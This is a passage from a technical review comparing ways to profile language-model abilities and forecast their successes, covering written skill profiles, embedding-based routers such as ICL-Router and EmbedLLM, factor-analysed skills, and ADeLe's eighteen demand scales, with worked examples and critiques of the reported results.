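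Three other models judged 94.1% of a sample of the annotated skills to be relevant. The rate was about the same for questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, so a mistaken solution can still list the right skills. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had overall accuracies within 0.4% of one another, but the slices showed that Gemini was 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law.

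Both methods require a choice about how broad each skill should be. "Algebra" may be too vague to be useful, and "factoring cubics with integer roots" may cover only three questions. EvalTree avoids making this choice in advance by building a tree of skills. Zeng and colleagues had a language model describe the ability that each question requires, converted the descriptions to embeddings, and grouped them into clusters. They then kept splitting the clusters until each branch ended in a single question. A language model named each cluster, from the bottom up, by summarising the descriptions beneath it.

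The program looks for weaknesses by starting at the top of the tree and applying a statistical test at each node as it moves down. The user sets a threshold, say 60%, and the program tests whether the model's accuracy at the node is further below 60% than chance would explain. A node with 18 right answers out of 40 counts as weak, because a model with a true rate of 60% would do that badly only about 4% of the time. A node with 9 right out of 20 has the same 45% accuracy but doesn't count as weak, because the same model would do that badly about 13% of the time. The program reports a node as a weakness only if all its sufficiently large branches also count as weak. If a model fails at abstract algebra but can add and multiply, "algebra" is too broad a name for the problem, so the program continues down the tree.

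This test accounts for only some of the noise that makes MODEL-SAT's 20-question scores hard to interpret. Zeng and colleagues do not correct for the number of nodes tested, and suggest choosing a stricter threshold instead. If a model's true accuracy were 60% at each of 100 nodes, about five would still look like weaknesses at the usual 5% level.

### Training on the named weaknesses

One way to check a list of a model's weaknesses is to train the model on them and see whether it improves. Murahari and colleagues did this with Llama 2 on DialogSum, a set of conversations to summarise. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which is based on overlap with a reference summary. Adding training examples from three weak domains (leisure, food ordering and hospitality) raised the overall score 4.1 points more than adding the same number of random examples did. Within the three domains, the advantage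 was 2.9 to 5.4 points.

However, extra examples about restaurants will probably improve summaries of conversations in restaurants whether or not the model was weak there. A fairer control would have added examples from domains where Llama 2 was already strong. The experiment also used the domain labels to choose the examples, so it did not test the written advice.

EvalTree's experiment comes closer because it used the written descriptions themselves. Zeng and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of weaknesses and had it write new training problems to match. Training on these problems raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 2.5 times as much as training on problems written from a general description of the benchmark. Part of the difference could come from variety, since twenty descriptions probably lead to more diverse problems than one. But problems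 written from the weaknesses QualEval identified, which also provide variety, led to smaller gains.

A description good enough to guide training should also give a reader some idea of where the model will fail, but it can be badly wrong about the cause. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and found that GPT-4 ranked surprisingly low on "inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication". Many of the requests in that group were toxic. GPT-4 had refused them, and voters preferred weaker models that complied. Someone who read only the description would conclude that GPT-4 was bad at delicate conversations and expect it to handle an honest request for help badly, when it would probably handle one well.

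### Whether the weaknesses persist

Zeng and colleagues found that a model that is weak at something on one set of questions is generally weak at it on another, which is what matters for a forecast. They sorted new questions into the tree, and accuracy on those in the weak branches usually fell below the chosen threshold. This also worked across datasets, with weaknesses from MATH tested on CollegeMath, and weaknesses from one collection of user conversations tested on two others. The cards were never tested on unseen datasets, though here the subject stayed the same. Because the program placed each new question by comparing embeddings, the result depends as much on the embeddings as on the written descriptions.

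Moayeri and colleagues tested their set of skills by using it to route each question to one of three models. They compared the models' accuracies on the relevant skills, leaving out the question itself, and chose the model with the best weighted average. Skills with fewer questions counted for more, so if a question needs algebra (a slice of 1,000 questions) and molar mass (a slice of 100), molar mass gets ten times the weight. Accuracy was up to 3.2% higher than with any one model used throughout, and 3.5% to 6.8% higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. These gains are relative to single models, though, and a router that knew only that a question was about law could also have avoided Gemini.

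They also found that a model's accuracies on different skills in MMLU-Pro, which has no images, correlated strongly with its accuracies on the same skills in benchmarks with images (r of at least 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match). This correlation could arise because some skills are harder than others for every model, so it isn't firm evidence that skills carry over. If all three models got 90% on percentages and 50% on reading graphs in both kinds of benchmark, the correlation would be perfect but wouldn't help tell the models apart. A more demanding test would correlate the differences between models, such as Gemini's lead over GPT-4o on each skill.

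In *TIDE*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) retested QualEval and EvalTree on more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They took 3,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, using half to find weaknesses and the other half to check them. The table shows how many points lower a model's accuracy was on the named weaknesses than on the benchmark overall, averaged here over five models. A drop near zero means that the model did about as well on the supposed weaknesses as on the whole benchmark.

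| Benchmark | QualEval | EvalTree | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 0.8 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 1.5 | 14.4 | 24.8 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 0.3 | 1.2 | 6.8 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 4.5 | 1.6 | 14.8 |

The weaknesses QualEval found mostly disappeared on new questions. Those EvalTree found persisted on two of the benchmarks and nearly disappeared on the others. Chen and colleagues also checked whether the weaknesses ranked in the same order, from worst to mildest, in the first and second halves. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It averaged about 0.3 for QualEval, 0.4 for EvalTree and 0.9 for TIDE.

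TIDE does better than EvalTree because it uses the model's results to choose the groups. EvalTree groups questions with similar descriptions, even if half of them are easy for the model and half are hard. In TIDE, a language model proposes several ways to divide the questions, without access to the results, and the program keeps the division that best separates successes from failures. Suppose a model gets 70% of a set right. The variance for right-or-wrong answers is p × (1 − p), where p is the fraction correct, so here it is 0.21. Dividing the set by topic might produce two halves with 70% each, leaving the variance unchanged. Dividing it by the size of the numbers involved might produce halves with 90% and 50%, which lowers the average variance to 0.17, so the program would choose this division. When TIDE profiles several models together, it also favours divisions that reveal large gaps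 between them.

Comparisons on the narrowest topics may still be unreliable. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on contract law by 88.9% to 77.8%. Those percentages match 16 and 14 right answers out of 18, and if the test had only about that many contract-law questions, the gap could easily be due to chance.

### Readers as forecasters

A direct test would give one group of readers a model's prose profile and another group only its scores, then ask both to predict the model's answers to new questions. The matching game appears to be the closest anyone has come, but its reader was a language model that could already see the answers. Later work has mostly been about producing or presenting profiles. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a system in which one model invents tasks for another and then writes a report on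 its abilities and typical mistakes. The paper recommends using the reports to supplement existing tests, with some manual review. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents evaluation records in plain language for regulators and other non-specialists. People interviewed about the cards were generally positive, and one praised the time they saved, but their approval doesn't show that the cards help readers predict a model's performance.

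There is more evidence on a related question, whether language models can predict their own results. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, although most predicted better than chance which tasks they would pass. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among the Claude models. After seeing their own failures on earlier tasks, some models became less overconfident and made better decisions about which tasks to take on, but others did not.

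*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a similar experiment on behaviour more broadly. When models were given only a description of a situation, their statements about what they would do had almost no correlation with what they did (r = 0.04). Showing a model its own measured history raised the correlation to 0.19, and showing it the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. Even a correlation of 0.24 accounts for less than 6% of the variation in behaviour. These models were reading about themselves, and the results might be different for a model reading about another, or for forecasts of right and wrong answers. The experiment also predicted each model's behaviour from the measured behaviour of other models, and a similar control would suit Report Cards. Some readers would get the card of a different model of similar strength. If they forecast as well as readers with the right card, then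 the right card's specific details, such as those about Newton's third law, did not improve the forecasts.

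## The view that vectors record abilities better than words

Scores and prose summaries both discard most of a model's results. MODEL-SAT reduces 1,000 answers to 50 percentages, and PRESS reduces several batches of answers to a few paragraphs. A model can get 10 of 20 maths questions right in 184,756 different ways, and a list of scores records them all as "50%". Supporters of vectors prefer to keep the results as numbers and have a program find the patterns in them. No information is then lost in the wording, and nobody has to decide in advance which ability each question tests.

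The simplest record of this kind is a list of ones and zeros. In *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025) give every model the same small set of questions and write 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. A new model answers the same questions, and the router can then use its list without being retrained.

They route with a shorter profile, because a router that uses the full list of a thousand or more entries may overfit to individual questions. A program groups questions with similar embeddings, and a model's profile is its error rate in each group. For a new question, the router finds the nearest group and picks the model with the lowest error rate there, after adding a penalty for cost. The profile is still a list of average scores, which can hide differences within a group, but the groups have no names.

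### How ICL-Router builds a profile

*ICL-Router*, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and several universities, keeps the individual answers. The name refers to in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. The examples here are another model's successes and failures. Five hundred questions of 100 tokens each would make a prompt of 50,000 tokens, so the system replaces each question with a single vector.

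An embedding model first turns the question into 4,096 numbers. A small network called a projector then converts these into the form that the router, a language model with 7 billion parameters, takes as input. It does the same job as MODEL-SAT's connector. Every candidate model answers the same 500 questions, and the system pairs each question's vector with "Yes" if the answer was right and "No" if it was wrong:

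profile = (vector 1, Yes), (vector 2, No), (vector 3, No), … , (vector 500, Yes)

The router reads this sequence, followed by the vector of a new question, and the forecast is the probability it gives to "Yes":

forecast = P("Yes" | profile, new question)

Suppose a model's profile shows that it solved most of the counting problems and failed most of the geometry problems. If the new question is about counting the routes across a grid, the router should give more weight to the results on counting problems. It has no rule for this, so it has to learn from examples which past results are relevant.

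### Learning to read vectors

A language model trained only on text can't interpret these vectors at first. In the first stage of training, therefore, the router receives the vector of a question and has to write out the question itself. The loss is:

loss = −average of log P(next token | earlier tokens, question vector)

If the question is "What is 7 × 8?", the router could predict "What is" without the vector, but not the 7 or the 8. Giving the 7 a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the total loss before averaging, while a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1. To reduce the loss, the projector has to pass on the content of the question in a form the router can use. Training adjusts only the projector for one pass through the data, then both components for two more.

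Without this stage, ICL-Router's accuracy was 2.3 points lower on the datasets used in training and 2.4 points lower on others. Some of that drop may be due to less training overall.

In the second stage, the router predicts whether a model with a given profile answered a given question correctly. The loss is −log of the probability the router gave to the actual outcome. If the model was right, the loss is 0.22 for a forecast of 0.8 and 0.92 for a forecast of 0.4. Halving a set of accurate probabilities would increase this loss on average, but not MODEL-SAT's. There is therefore more reason to treat ICL-Router's output as a real probability, although the main experiments measure only routing.

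ICL-Router had only eight models in its training pool, so, like MODEL-SAT, it may have learned to recognise particular models instead of using their profiles. However, its performance improved when the researchers added new models, which is evidence against this.

In *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere*, Lai and Ye (2026) address the problem more directly by training a router, RouteFM, on a different set of 6 to 24 anonymous models in each round, so it has to rely on the results it is given. RouteFM condenses a model's results into 24 vectors, none of which stands for a predefined skill. It also keeps the individual results, because condensing them can lose detail. Ye, who also worked on MODEL-SAT, has moved from written profiles to numerical ones.

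### How much detail helps

If the advantage of vectors is that they keep more detail, longer profiles should produce better forecasts. The ICL-Router experiments support this only up to a point:

| Questions in each profile | Accuracy on datasets used in training | Accuracy on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74.9% | 65.4% |
| 500 | 76.3% | 66.5% |
| 1,000 | 75.8% | 65.7% |

The average covers about 1,570 test questions from the training datasets, so its standard error is roughly one point. Comparing profile lengths on the same questions is more precise than that, but the differences are still small. Including five times as many results in a profile raised the average by about one point, and doubling the number again did not raise it further. The researchers suggest that the extra results were redundant or noisy.

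The choice of questions may matter as much as their number. The 500 questions are hard, and only a few of the candidate models can answer them. As with MODEL-SAT's core tasks, the profile therefore depends on which models were available at the time.

ICL-Router also routed more accurately than a rebuilt MODEL-SAT in its developers' tests. But the two systems differ in how detailed their profiles are and in which models read them, so the result doesn't show whether vectors are better than words.

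### One vector for each model

A profile can be much more compact than 500 pairs. *EmbedLLM* (Zhuang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) represents each model by a single vector, learned from the results of 112 models on 36,054 questions. The vectors start with arbitrary values, and training adjusts them until they help predict which questions each model gets right.

To make a forecast, the program converts the question's embedding to the same length as the model's vector, multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and adds up the products after multiplying each by a learned weight. It then turns the sum x into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Suppose a model has the vector (2, −1) and all the weights are 1. A question with the vector (1.5, 0.5) gives products of 3 and −0.5, a sum of 2.5 and a forecast of 92%. A question with the vector (0.2, 2) gives products of 0.4 and −2, a sum of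 −1.6 and a forecast of 17%. The two numbers in the model's vector act like abilities, but they are set during training and nobody knows how to name them.

These forecasts were right for 74.1% of new questions from the same ten benchmarks. A simpler method, which looks up the most similar past questions and checks whether the model got them right, was right for 71.5%, so the extra training brought a modest gain. In tests of routing, Lu and colleagues found no clear advantage for trained routers over this kind of lookup when both used the same question vectors.

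Zhuang and colleagues also tested whether the vectors could predict results on benchmarks left out of training. They left out each of ten benchmarks in turn and learned the vectors from the other nine. Using some models' results on the omitted benchmark, they fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from a model's vector, then used it to rank the remaining models. They did this for 100 random divisions of the models. For seven benchmarks, the predicted and actual rankings were significantly correlated in at least 93 of the 100 divisions. For the other three, including the very difficult science questions of GPQA, this happened in only 3 to 10. Chance alone would produce about five at the 5% significance level they used, so the vectors were close to useless for predicting rankings on those three.

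EmbedLLM, like Model Spider, needs retraining for each new model, whereas with ICL-Router the new model only has to answer the 500 profile questions.

Later systems keep the single vector but avoid the retraining. *Breaking Model Lock-in* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses existing models' results to estimate each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. It then holds those estimates fixed and looks for the ability vector that best explains a new model's answers to a small set of anchor questions. *ABLE* (2026) describes vectors that a program computes separately for each model. A router using them reached 67.6% accuracy, slightly higher than with EmbedLLM's vectors.

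### Finding skills in a table of scores

A vector of abilities can have readable labels. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and used factor analysis to explain the 2,640 scores with a small number of underlying skills. Psychologists use the same method to look for general traits behind people's answers to questionnaires. The basic formula is:

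scores = skills × loadings + task-specific remainder

Each model has a number for each skill, and a loading shows how strongly a task depends on a skill. If models that do well on one task also tend to do well on another, the two tasks probably share a skill, so the program looks for loadings that reproduce the correlations between tasks as closely as possible. For instance, QQP and MRPC both test whether two pieces of text mean the same thing, and they have loadings of 0.86 and 0.85 on one skill. That skill alone implies a correlation between them of 0.86 × 0.85 = 0.73.

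Maimon and colleagues kept eight skills, then had language models suggest a name for each based on the tasks with the highest loadings on it. The calculations don't use the names. One skill links arithmetic with writing faithful summaries of long texts, which someone designing a profile by hand would probably have kept separate.

The names can still suggest more than the skills explain. The highest loading for "social and ethical judgment" is 0.38, so the skill explains only about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variation in even its most typical task. The skills also aren't unique, because different sets of loadings can fit the same correlations equally well. The program picks a set that is easy to interpret. Earlier factor studies settled on fewer, broader abilities.

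An example with three models shows how this helps in choosing a model. Scores are in points above or below the average of a larger group of models, and the example leaves out the task-specific remainder.

| | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Summaries | Reading quiz | Arithmetic | Unit conversion | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | −10 | 10 | 8 | −10 | −8 | 0 |
| Model B | −5 | 25 | −5 | −4 | 25 | 20 | 9 |
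| Model C | 10 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 6.75 |

The scores for summaries and the reading quiz rise and fall together, as do the scores for arithmetic and unit conversion, so two skills are enough to explain all four columns. Summaries have a loading of 1 on skill 1, and the quiz has 0.8. Arithmetic and unit conversion have loadings of 1 and 0.8 on skill 2.

Now a user wants the best model for questions about contracts. The user tests only A and B, which score 6 points and 1 point above average. If x and y are the new task's loadings on the two skills, then:

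A: 10x − 10y = 6
B: −5x + 25y = 1

The solution is x = 0.8 and y = 0.2, so the task depends mostly on skill 1. The forecast for C is 10 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 9 points above average. The user should choose C, even though B has the best average on the earlier tasks and C has never answered a question about contracts.

With the real table, Maimon and colleagues test 12 varied models on the new task, estimate its eight loadings from the results, and predict the scores of the other 48 models. Twelve results are too few to average out much of the error in eight estimates, and the error can grow in the predictions. In the example, if bad luck lowered A's score by 4 points, the prediction for C would fall by 5.5.

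In tests that left out one task at a time, predicted and actual scores had an average correlation above 0.85 for tasks similar to others in the table, but the errors were larger for unusual tasks. Part of the correlation may arise because some models are better at nearly everything, which a single overall average would also capture. When the researchers estimated the skill loadings from 48 earlier models, the error in reconstructing scores was three to four times as large for newer models as for the earlier ones.

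The method also needs correct answers for the new task, and it predicts average scores rather than success on a single instruction. EmbedLLM applies much the same multiplication to individual questions. It estimates a question's loadings from its text, without first running any model on the question. The forecast's accuracy therefore depends on how much information the question's embedding contains about the abilities the question requires.

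### What question vectors leave out

An embedding mainly represents what a text is about, and a text's topic can be a poor guide to which model will succeed. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) took questions from two routing benchmarks, each made up of several datasets, and found the 100 most similar questions for each one. More than 95% of these neighbours came from the same dataset as the question. Relying on such neighbours works well while the router has results from that dataset.

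With a question's own dataset removed, most of the question's neighbours came from one other dataset with a similar topic or format. That dataset was rarely the one that best predicted which model to choose, so a router that relied on neighbours did no better than the best single model.

Torti and colleagues then replaced the embeddings with vectors taken from inside a language model as it processed the question. The same router's score, which is accuracy minus a penalty for cost, rose from 0.66 to 0.70 on one benchmark and from 0.75 to 0.77 on the other. The neighbours found with these vectors more often had the same answer format as the question, but this explained only part of the gain.

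The result supports numerical profiles in general, but it weakens the claim that they lose nothing. ICL-Router uses ordinary text embeddings. Its router can learn to use more than simple similarity, but it can't recover information the embedding left out.

### Profiles that people can check

ICL-Router raises two objections to MODEL-SAT's profiles. One is that people must write the descriptions by hand, which is a much weaker objection now that EvalTree and TIDE have language models write them. The other is that the writer must already know what a benchmark measures. This is harder to answer, as EvalTree's misleading label for GPT-4's refusals showed. A profile without labels can't mislead a reader in this way.

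The usual reply is that people can inspect, correct and add to a written profile. There is a similar debate in research on recommender systems, which commonly represent each user as a vector. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) argues instead for "scrutable" profiles, meaning text short and clear enough for someone to review and edit. For example, a shopper could delete a mistaken interest in horror films. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that an expert could add the languages that a model supports.

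Editing a profile is useful only if it changes the right forecasts. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, tested this with a film recommender. When they changed a profile from romantic comedies to crime thrillers, predicted ratings rose by 0.07 on average, and by almost the same amount for romance, action and crime. Crime films went from 28% of the top 50 recommendations to 30%. The researchers attribute these results to training the recommender to predict ratings instead of rank films, not to the use of text.

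A forecaster of model performance could have the same fault. If someone changed "35% on Medicine" to "85%" in a MODEL-SAT profile, the forecasts might rise for every instruction, medical or not. Anyone relying on such edits can test for this by changing one line at a time and checking which forecasts change.

ICL-Router's vectors are also more like written profiles than they appear. A person can't read the vectors, but can read the 500 questions used to make them and change a "No" to "Yes" where the grading was wrong. Adding a supported language would take more work, because someone would have to test the model on questions in that language, but the profile would then contain test results instead of a developer's claim. A person can't correct EmbedLLM's vectors this way, because no single number in them comes from a particular question.

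## The view that forecasts need the demands of each task measured on the same scales

A forecast requires the demands of the task as well as a profile of the model's abilities. A model that scores 80% in mathematics can surely add 17 and 25, but it may well fail an olympiad problem. Both questions are mathematics, so neither the score nor the topic distinguishes them. People who hold this view therefore rate every question for how much of each ability it requires, called its demand level, and measure the model's abilities on the same scales. A reader can then check whether the model's abilities meet the question's demands.

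Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), who are mainly from the University of Cambridge, Microsoft Research Asia and the Universitat Politècnica de València, introduced the most developed system of this kind, ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Nature published the paper under the same title on 1 April 2026, with a supplement that includes further tests with other raters and other sets of scales (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

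### Eighteen scales

Eleven of ADeLe's scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge of the natural, social, formal and applied sciences, and of everyday life. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover things that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that a similar question has appeared in books, tests or on the internet, where a model could have memorised the answer. Volume is how long a competent person would need to answer the question. Ten simple additions take no more mathematical ability than one, but a model is more likely to make a mistake in at least one of them.

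A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options. A program calculates it from the number of options.

Each of the 18 scales has a rubric, a written guide to the levels from 0 to 5 with three example questions for each level. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives examples from the rubric for spatial and physical reasoning:

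| Level | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| 0 | Copying text from one document to another without regard to layout |
| 3 | Picturing the path of a thrown ball and predicting where it lands in a light wind |
| 5 | Writing assembly instructions for a complex mechanical device |

The scales for academic knowledge mostly follow the school system, from elementary school at level 1 to graduate study at level 5. A single question usually has very different levels on different scales. In a well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest this puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

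GPT-4o used a rubric for each scale to assign every question a level. It rated 16,108 questions on 18 scales, producing 289,944 ratings. The questions cover 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks, including university entrance exams, olympiad mathematics, medical calculations and puzzles about dates. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* lists 5,631 questions from MMLU-Pro, more than a third of the total.

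ADeLe's levels are supposed to be absolute, and a question's level doesn't depend on which models exist. The choice of MODEL-SAT's core questions does, and the skills that Maimon and colleagues found could change if they added more models to their table. In principle, an ADeLe question is at level 3 if a group of 1,000 people would have a 95% chance of including someone who can answer it, and at level 4 if that would take 10,000 people. In practice, GPT-4o assigns levels using written descriptions of them. A follow-up project has tried to tie the levels to data on human test-takers, but *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes the project's extrapolation to the world population as still too fragile to rely on.

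### Reading an ability off a curve

To measure a model, a tester runs it on the whole set of questions and plots its success rate at each demand level, one scale at a time. The success rate generally falls as the level rises, and a program fits an S-shaped curve to the points. The usual formula for such a curve is:

P(success at level d) = 1 / (1 + e^(s × (d − a)))

Here s is how steeply the curve falls, and a is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. That level is the model's ability. Suppose a model has these success rates on questions about natural science:

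| Demand level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% |

The curve with s = 1 and a = 4 fits the model's results, so its ability is 4. This means that it gets half of the questions at level 4 right, about three-quarters of those at level 3, and some of those at level 5.

A question about chemistry may also require difficult mathematics, so a model could fail because of either. To limit this problem, the program uses a question for a given scale only if its level on every other scale is no higher. For example, a question with level 3 for natural science and level 5 for mathematics does not count towards the natural-science curve.

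The program also assumes that every model's success rate is zero at an imaginary level 20, which keeps the curve sloping downwards. The ability that Zhou and colleagues report is technically the area under this curve. For a strong model, the area is nearly the same as the halfway point (4.02 in the example). Using the area also avoids giving a negative ability to a weak model that fails even the easiest questions.

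Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on 3,785 questions, of which it got 62% right. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the 699 level-5 questions another 500 times would lower the model's accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3, because its success rate at each level would stay the same. This is the main argument for reporting abilities instead of scores. Abilities are also easy to put into words. A reader can look up levels 4 and 5 in the rubric and learn that the model correctly answers about half of the questions that need undergraduate-level science, and fewer of those that need graduate study.

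### The forecasting experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested forecasts for 15 models, from Babbage-002, which got 10.2% of the questions right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84.3%. For each model they trained a separate forecaster, a random forest that used a question's 18 levels and its unguessability to estimate the chance that the model would answer correctly. One tree might first check whether a question's demand for mathematical knowledge is above 3, then whether its demand for logical reasoning is above 4, and so on, until it reaches a group of past questions with similar levels. The forecast is based on how often the model got such questions right.

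The forecaster isn't given the ability profile. It learns about a model from thousands of that model's right and wrong answers, so the experiment tests how well demand levels describe questions but provides little evidence about how well the 18 abilities describe a model.

Two other forecasters used the text of the question instead of the levels. One was a random forest that used GloVe embeddings, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector and averages the vectors, ignoring word order. The other was Llama 3.1 8B, which Zhou and colleagues trained to predict success from the text. Training Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, compared with 4 seconds on a laptop chip for the demand-based forest once the ratings existed.

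The table gives two measures, each averaged over the models, with stronger models given more weight. The first is AUC, which measures how well the forecasts separate successes from failures (0.5 is no better than chance). The second is calibration error, the typical gap between the forecast and the actual success rate, where lower is better.

| What is new to the forecaster | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Trained Llama 3.1 8B |
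|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | AUC 0.839, error 0.011 | AUC 0.805, error 0.032 | AUC 0.840, error 0.043 |
| Whole tasks | AUC 0.810, error 0.022 | AUC 0.740, error 0.047 | AUC 0.788, error 0.075 |
| Whole benchmarks | AUC 0.747, error 0.037 | AUC 0.480, error 0.114 | AUC 0.692, error 0.121 |

On new questions from familiar tasks, forecasts based on demand levels were better calibrated than the trained language model's, but they separated successes from failures no better. On tasks or benchmarks the forecaster had never seen, they did better on both measures. Forecasts based on word embeddings were worse than chance on new benchmarks, which fits Torti and colleagues' finding that topic is a poor guide outside familiar datasets. But they used averaged GloVe vectors, a weak baseline, so the result doesn't show how well the modern embeddings in ICL-Router or EmbedLLM would have done.

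The forecasts' performance on new benchmarks also varied a great deal between models. For GPT-4o, the AUC of the demand-based forecasts fell from 0.882 on new questions to 0.826 on new benchmarks. For o1, it fell from 0.853 to 0.710. The drops were similar for the other reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. Zhou and colleagues give two explanations: the battery has too few questions that are hard for strong models, and its benchmarks overlap too little in the demands they make. More varied questions might therefore improve the forecasts, which are currently least reliable for reasoning models, the most capable type.

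The held-out benchmarks were also somewhat less new than the term "new benchmark" suggests, because 14 of the 20 benchmarks come from three collections. When the experimenters held out the SAT questions, the forecaster's training data still included questions from the GRE and GMAT, two other American admission tests. When they held out one set of questions about time, the training data still included five others. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes ADeLe as predicting success even on tasks that a model has never encountered. ADeLe can do so to a useful extent, but the evidence is strongest for tasks that resemble others in the battery.

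### The figure of 88%

*ADeLe*, Microsoft's web page on the project, reports a simpler result, about 88% accuracy in predicting the performance of models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on new tasks. GPT-4o got 71.3% of the battery right and Llama 68.3%, so always predicting success would be right that often. If the 88% is correct, the forecasts for GPT-4o are wrong about 12% of the time instead of about 29%, a large improvement, though smaller than the 88% alone suggests.

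However, the 88% may be an AUC rather than an accuracy. The AUC on new questions was 0.882 for GPT-4o and 0.870 for Llama, and someone may have turned these into percentages. An AUC of 0.88 means that in 88% of pairs consisting of one success and one failure, the success had the higher forecast, not that 88% of yes-or-no predictions are right.

Zhou and colleagues report how many of the forecasts for GPT-4o fell into each tenth of the range from 0 to 1, which lets us roughly estimate how often a yes-or-no prediction would be right. With calibration this good, predicting success for the 5,615 forecasts above 0.9 should be right about 95% of the time. For forecasts between 0.5 and 0.6, it would be right only about 55% of the time. Combining all ten groups gives an overall accuracy of about 83%. The AUC of 0.882 is for new questions from familiar tasks. On whole benchmarks that the forecaster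 hadn't seen, the AUC was 0.826 for GPT-4o and 0.818 for Llama.

### How much the separate scales add

Zhou and colleagues tested whether one difficulty rating would do as well as the 19 ratings, which might mostly measure how hard a question is. They asked GPT-4o to rate each question's overall difficulty from 1 to 5 and trained forecasters on that rating alone. They also tried Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort tasks into levels such as recalling, applying and evaluating. The table gives the average AUC.

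| Input to the forecaster | New questions | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 scales and unguessability | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| The six most useful of these | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Overall difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Overall difficulty and Bloom's taxonomy | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |

The separate scales clearly help on familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, the single difficulty rating achieved about four-fifths of their advantage over chance. The single rating did slightly better than all the scales together for the two largest reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training smaller models on the outputs of R1 (0.710 against 0.703, and 0.703 against 0.691). It did much worse for GPT-4o (0.733 against 0.826).

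Forecasts using six inputs did nearly as well on new benchmarks as those using all 19, but Zhou and colleagues chose the six after seeing which worked best on this battery. They argue against dropping the rest because the most useful scales differed between model families. For example, logical reasoning was the second most important scale for Llama models but was not in the top ten for the DeepSeek models.

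These results concern how well a forecaster can predict one model's successes and failures. ADeLe's good calibration should make its forecasts for different models comparable, and Zhou and colleagues mention routing as an application, but the experiment didn't test routing.

They did also try forecasting from the ability profile itself, with a formula that needs no training. It compares the model's ability with the question's demand on each scale, and turns each difference into a probability:

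chance on one scale = 1 / (1 + e^(demand − ability))

It then combines these chances and the chance of a lucky guess into one forecast. Zhou and colleagues illustrate why the method of combining them matters with a model that has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail, because its second ability is two levels too low. Its chances on the four scales are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their ordinary average is 67%, which would predict success. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four chances and takes the fourth root, gives more weight to low values and comes to 52%.

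With 18 scales, even the geometric mean can hide a weakness that would probably make the model fail. If the chance of success is 95% on 17 scales and 12% on the other, the geometric mean is still 85%. Using only the lowest chance would avoid this, but it would ignore the other scales and give great weight to any mistake in the ratings.

The best version of the formula, a compromise between the two kinds of mean, had an average AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.839 for the random forests on new questions. Its calibration error was 0.106, about ten times that of the random forests. So 18 abilities on a common scale are enough to forecast many successes and failures, but the probabilities are rough, and much of the accuracy in the main experiment came from training on each model's individual answers.

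That training also makes ADeLe slow to apply to a new model, which has to answer all 16,108 questions first. Zhou and colleagues made a shorter set of 6,179 questions, ADeLe-Light, by removing 90% of the questions whose levels were nearly the same as those of their neighbours. The ability profiles hardly changed, but this set is still six times as long as MODEL-SAT's.

### Can a language model rate the questions?

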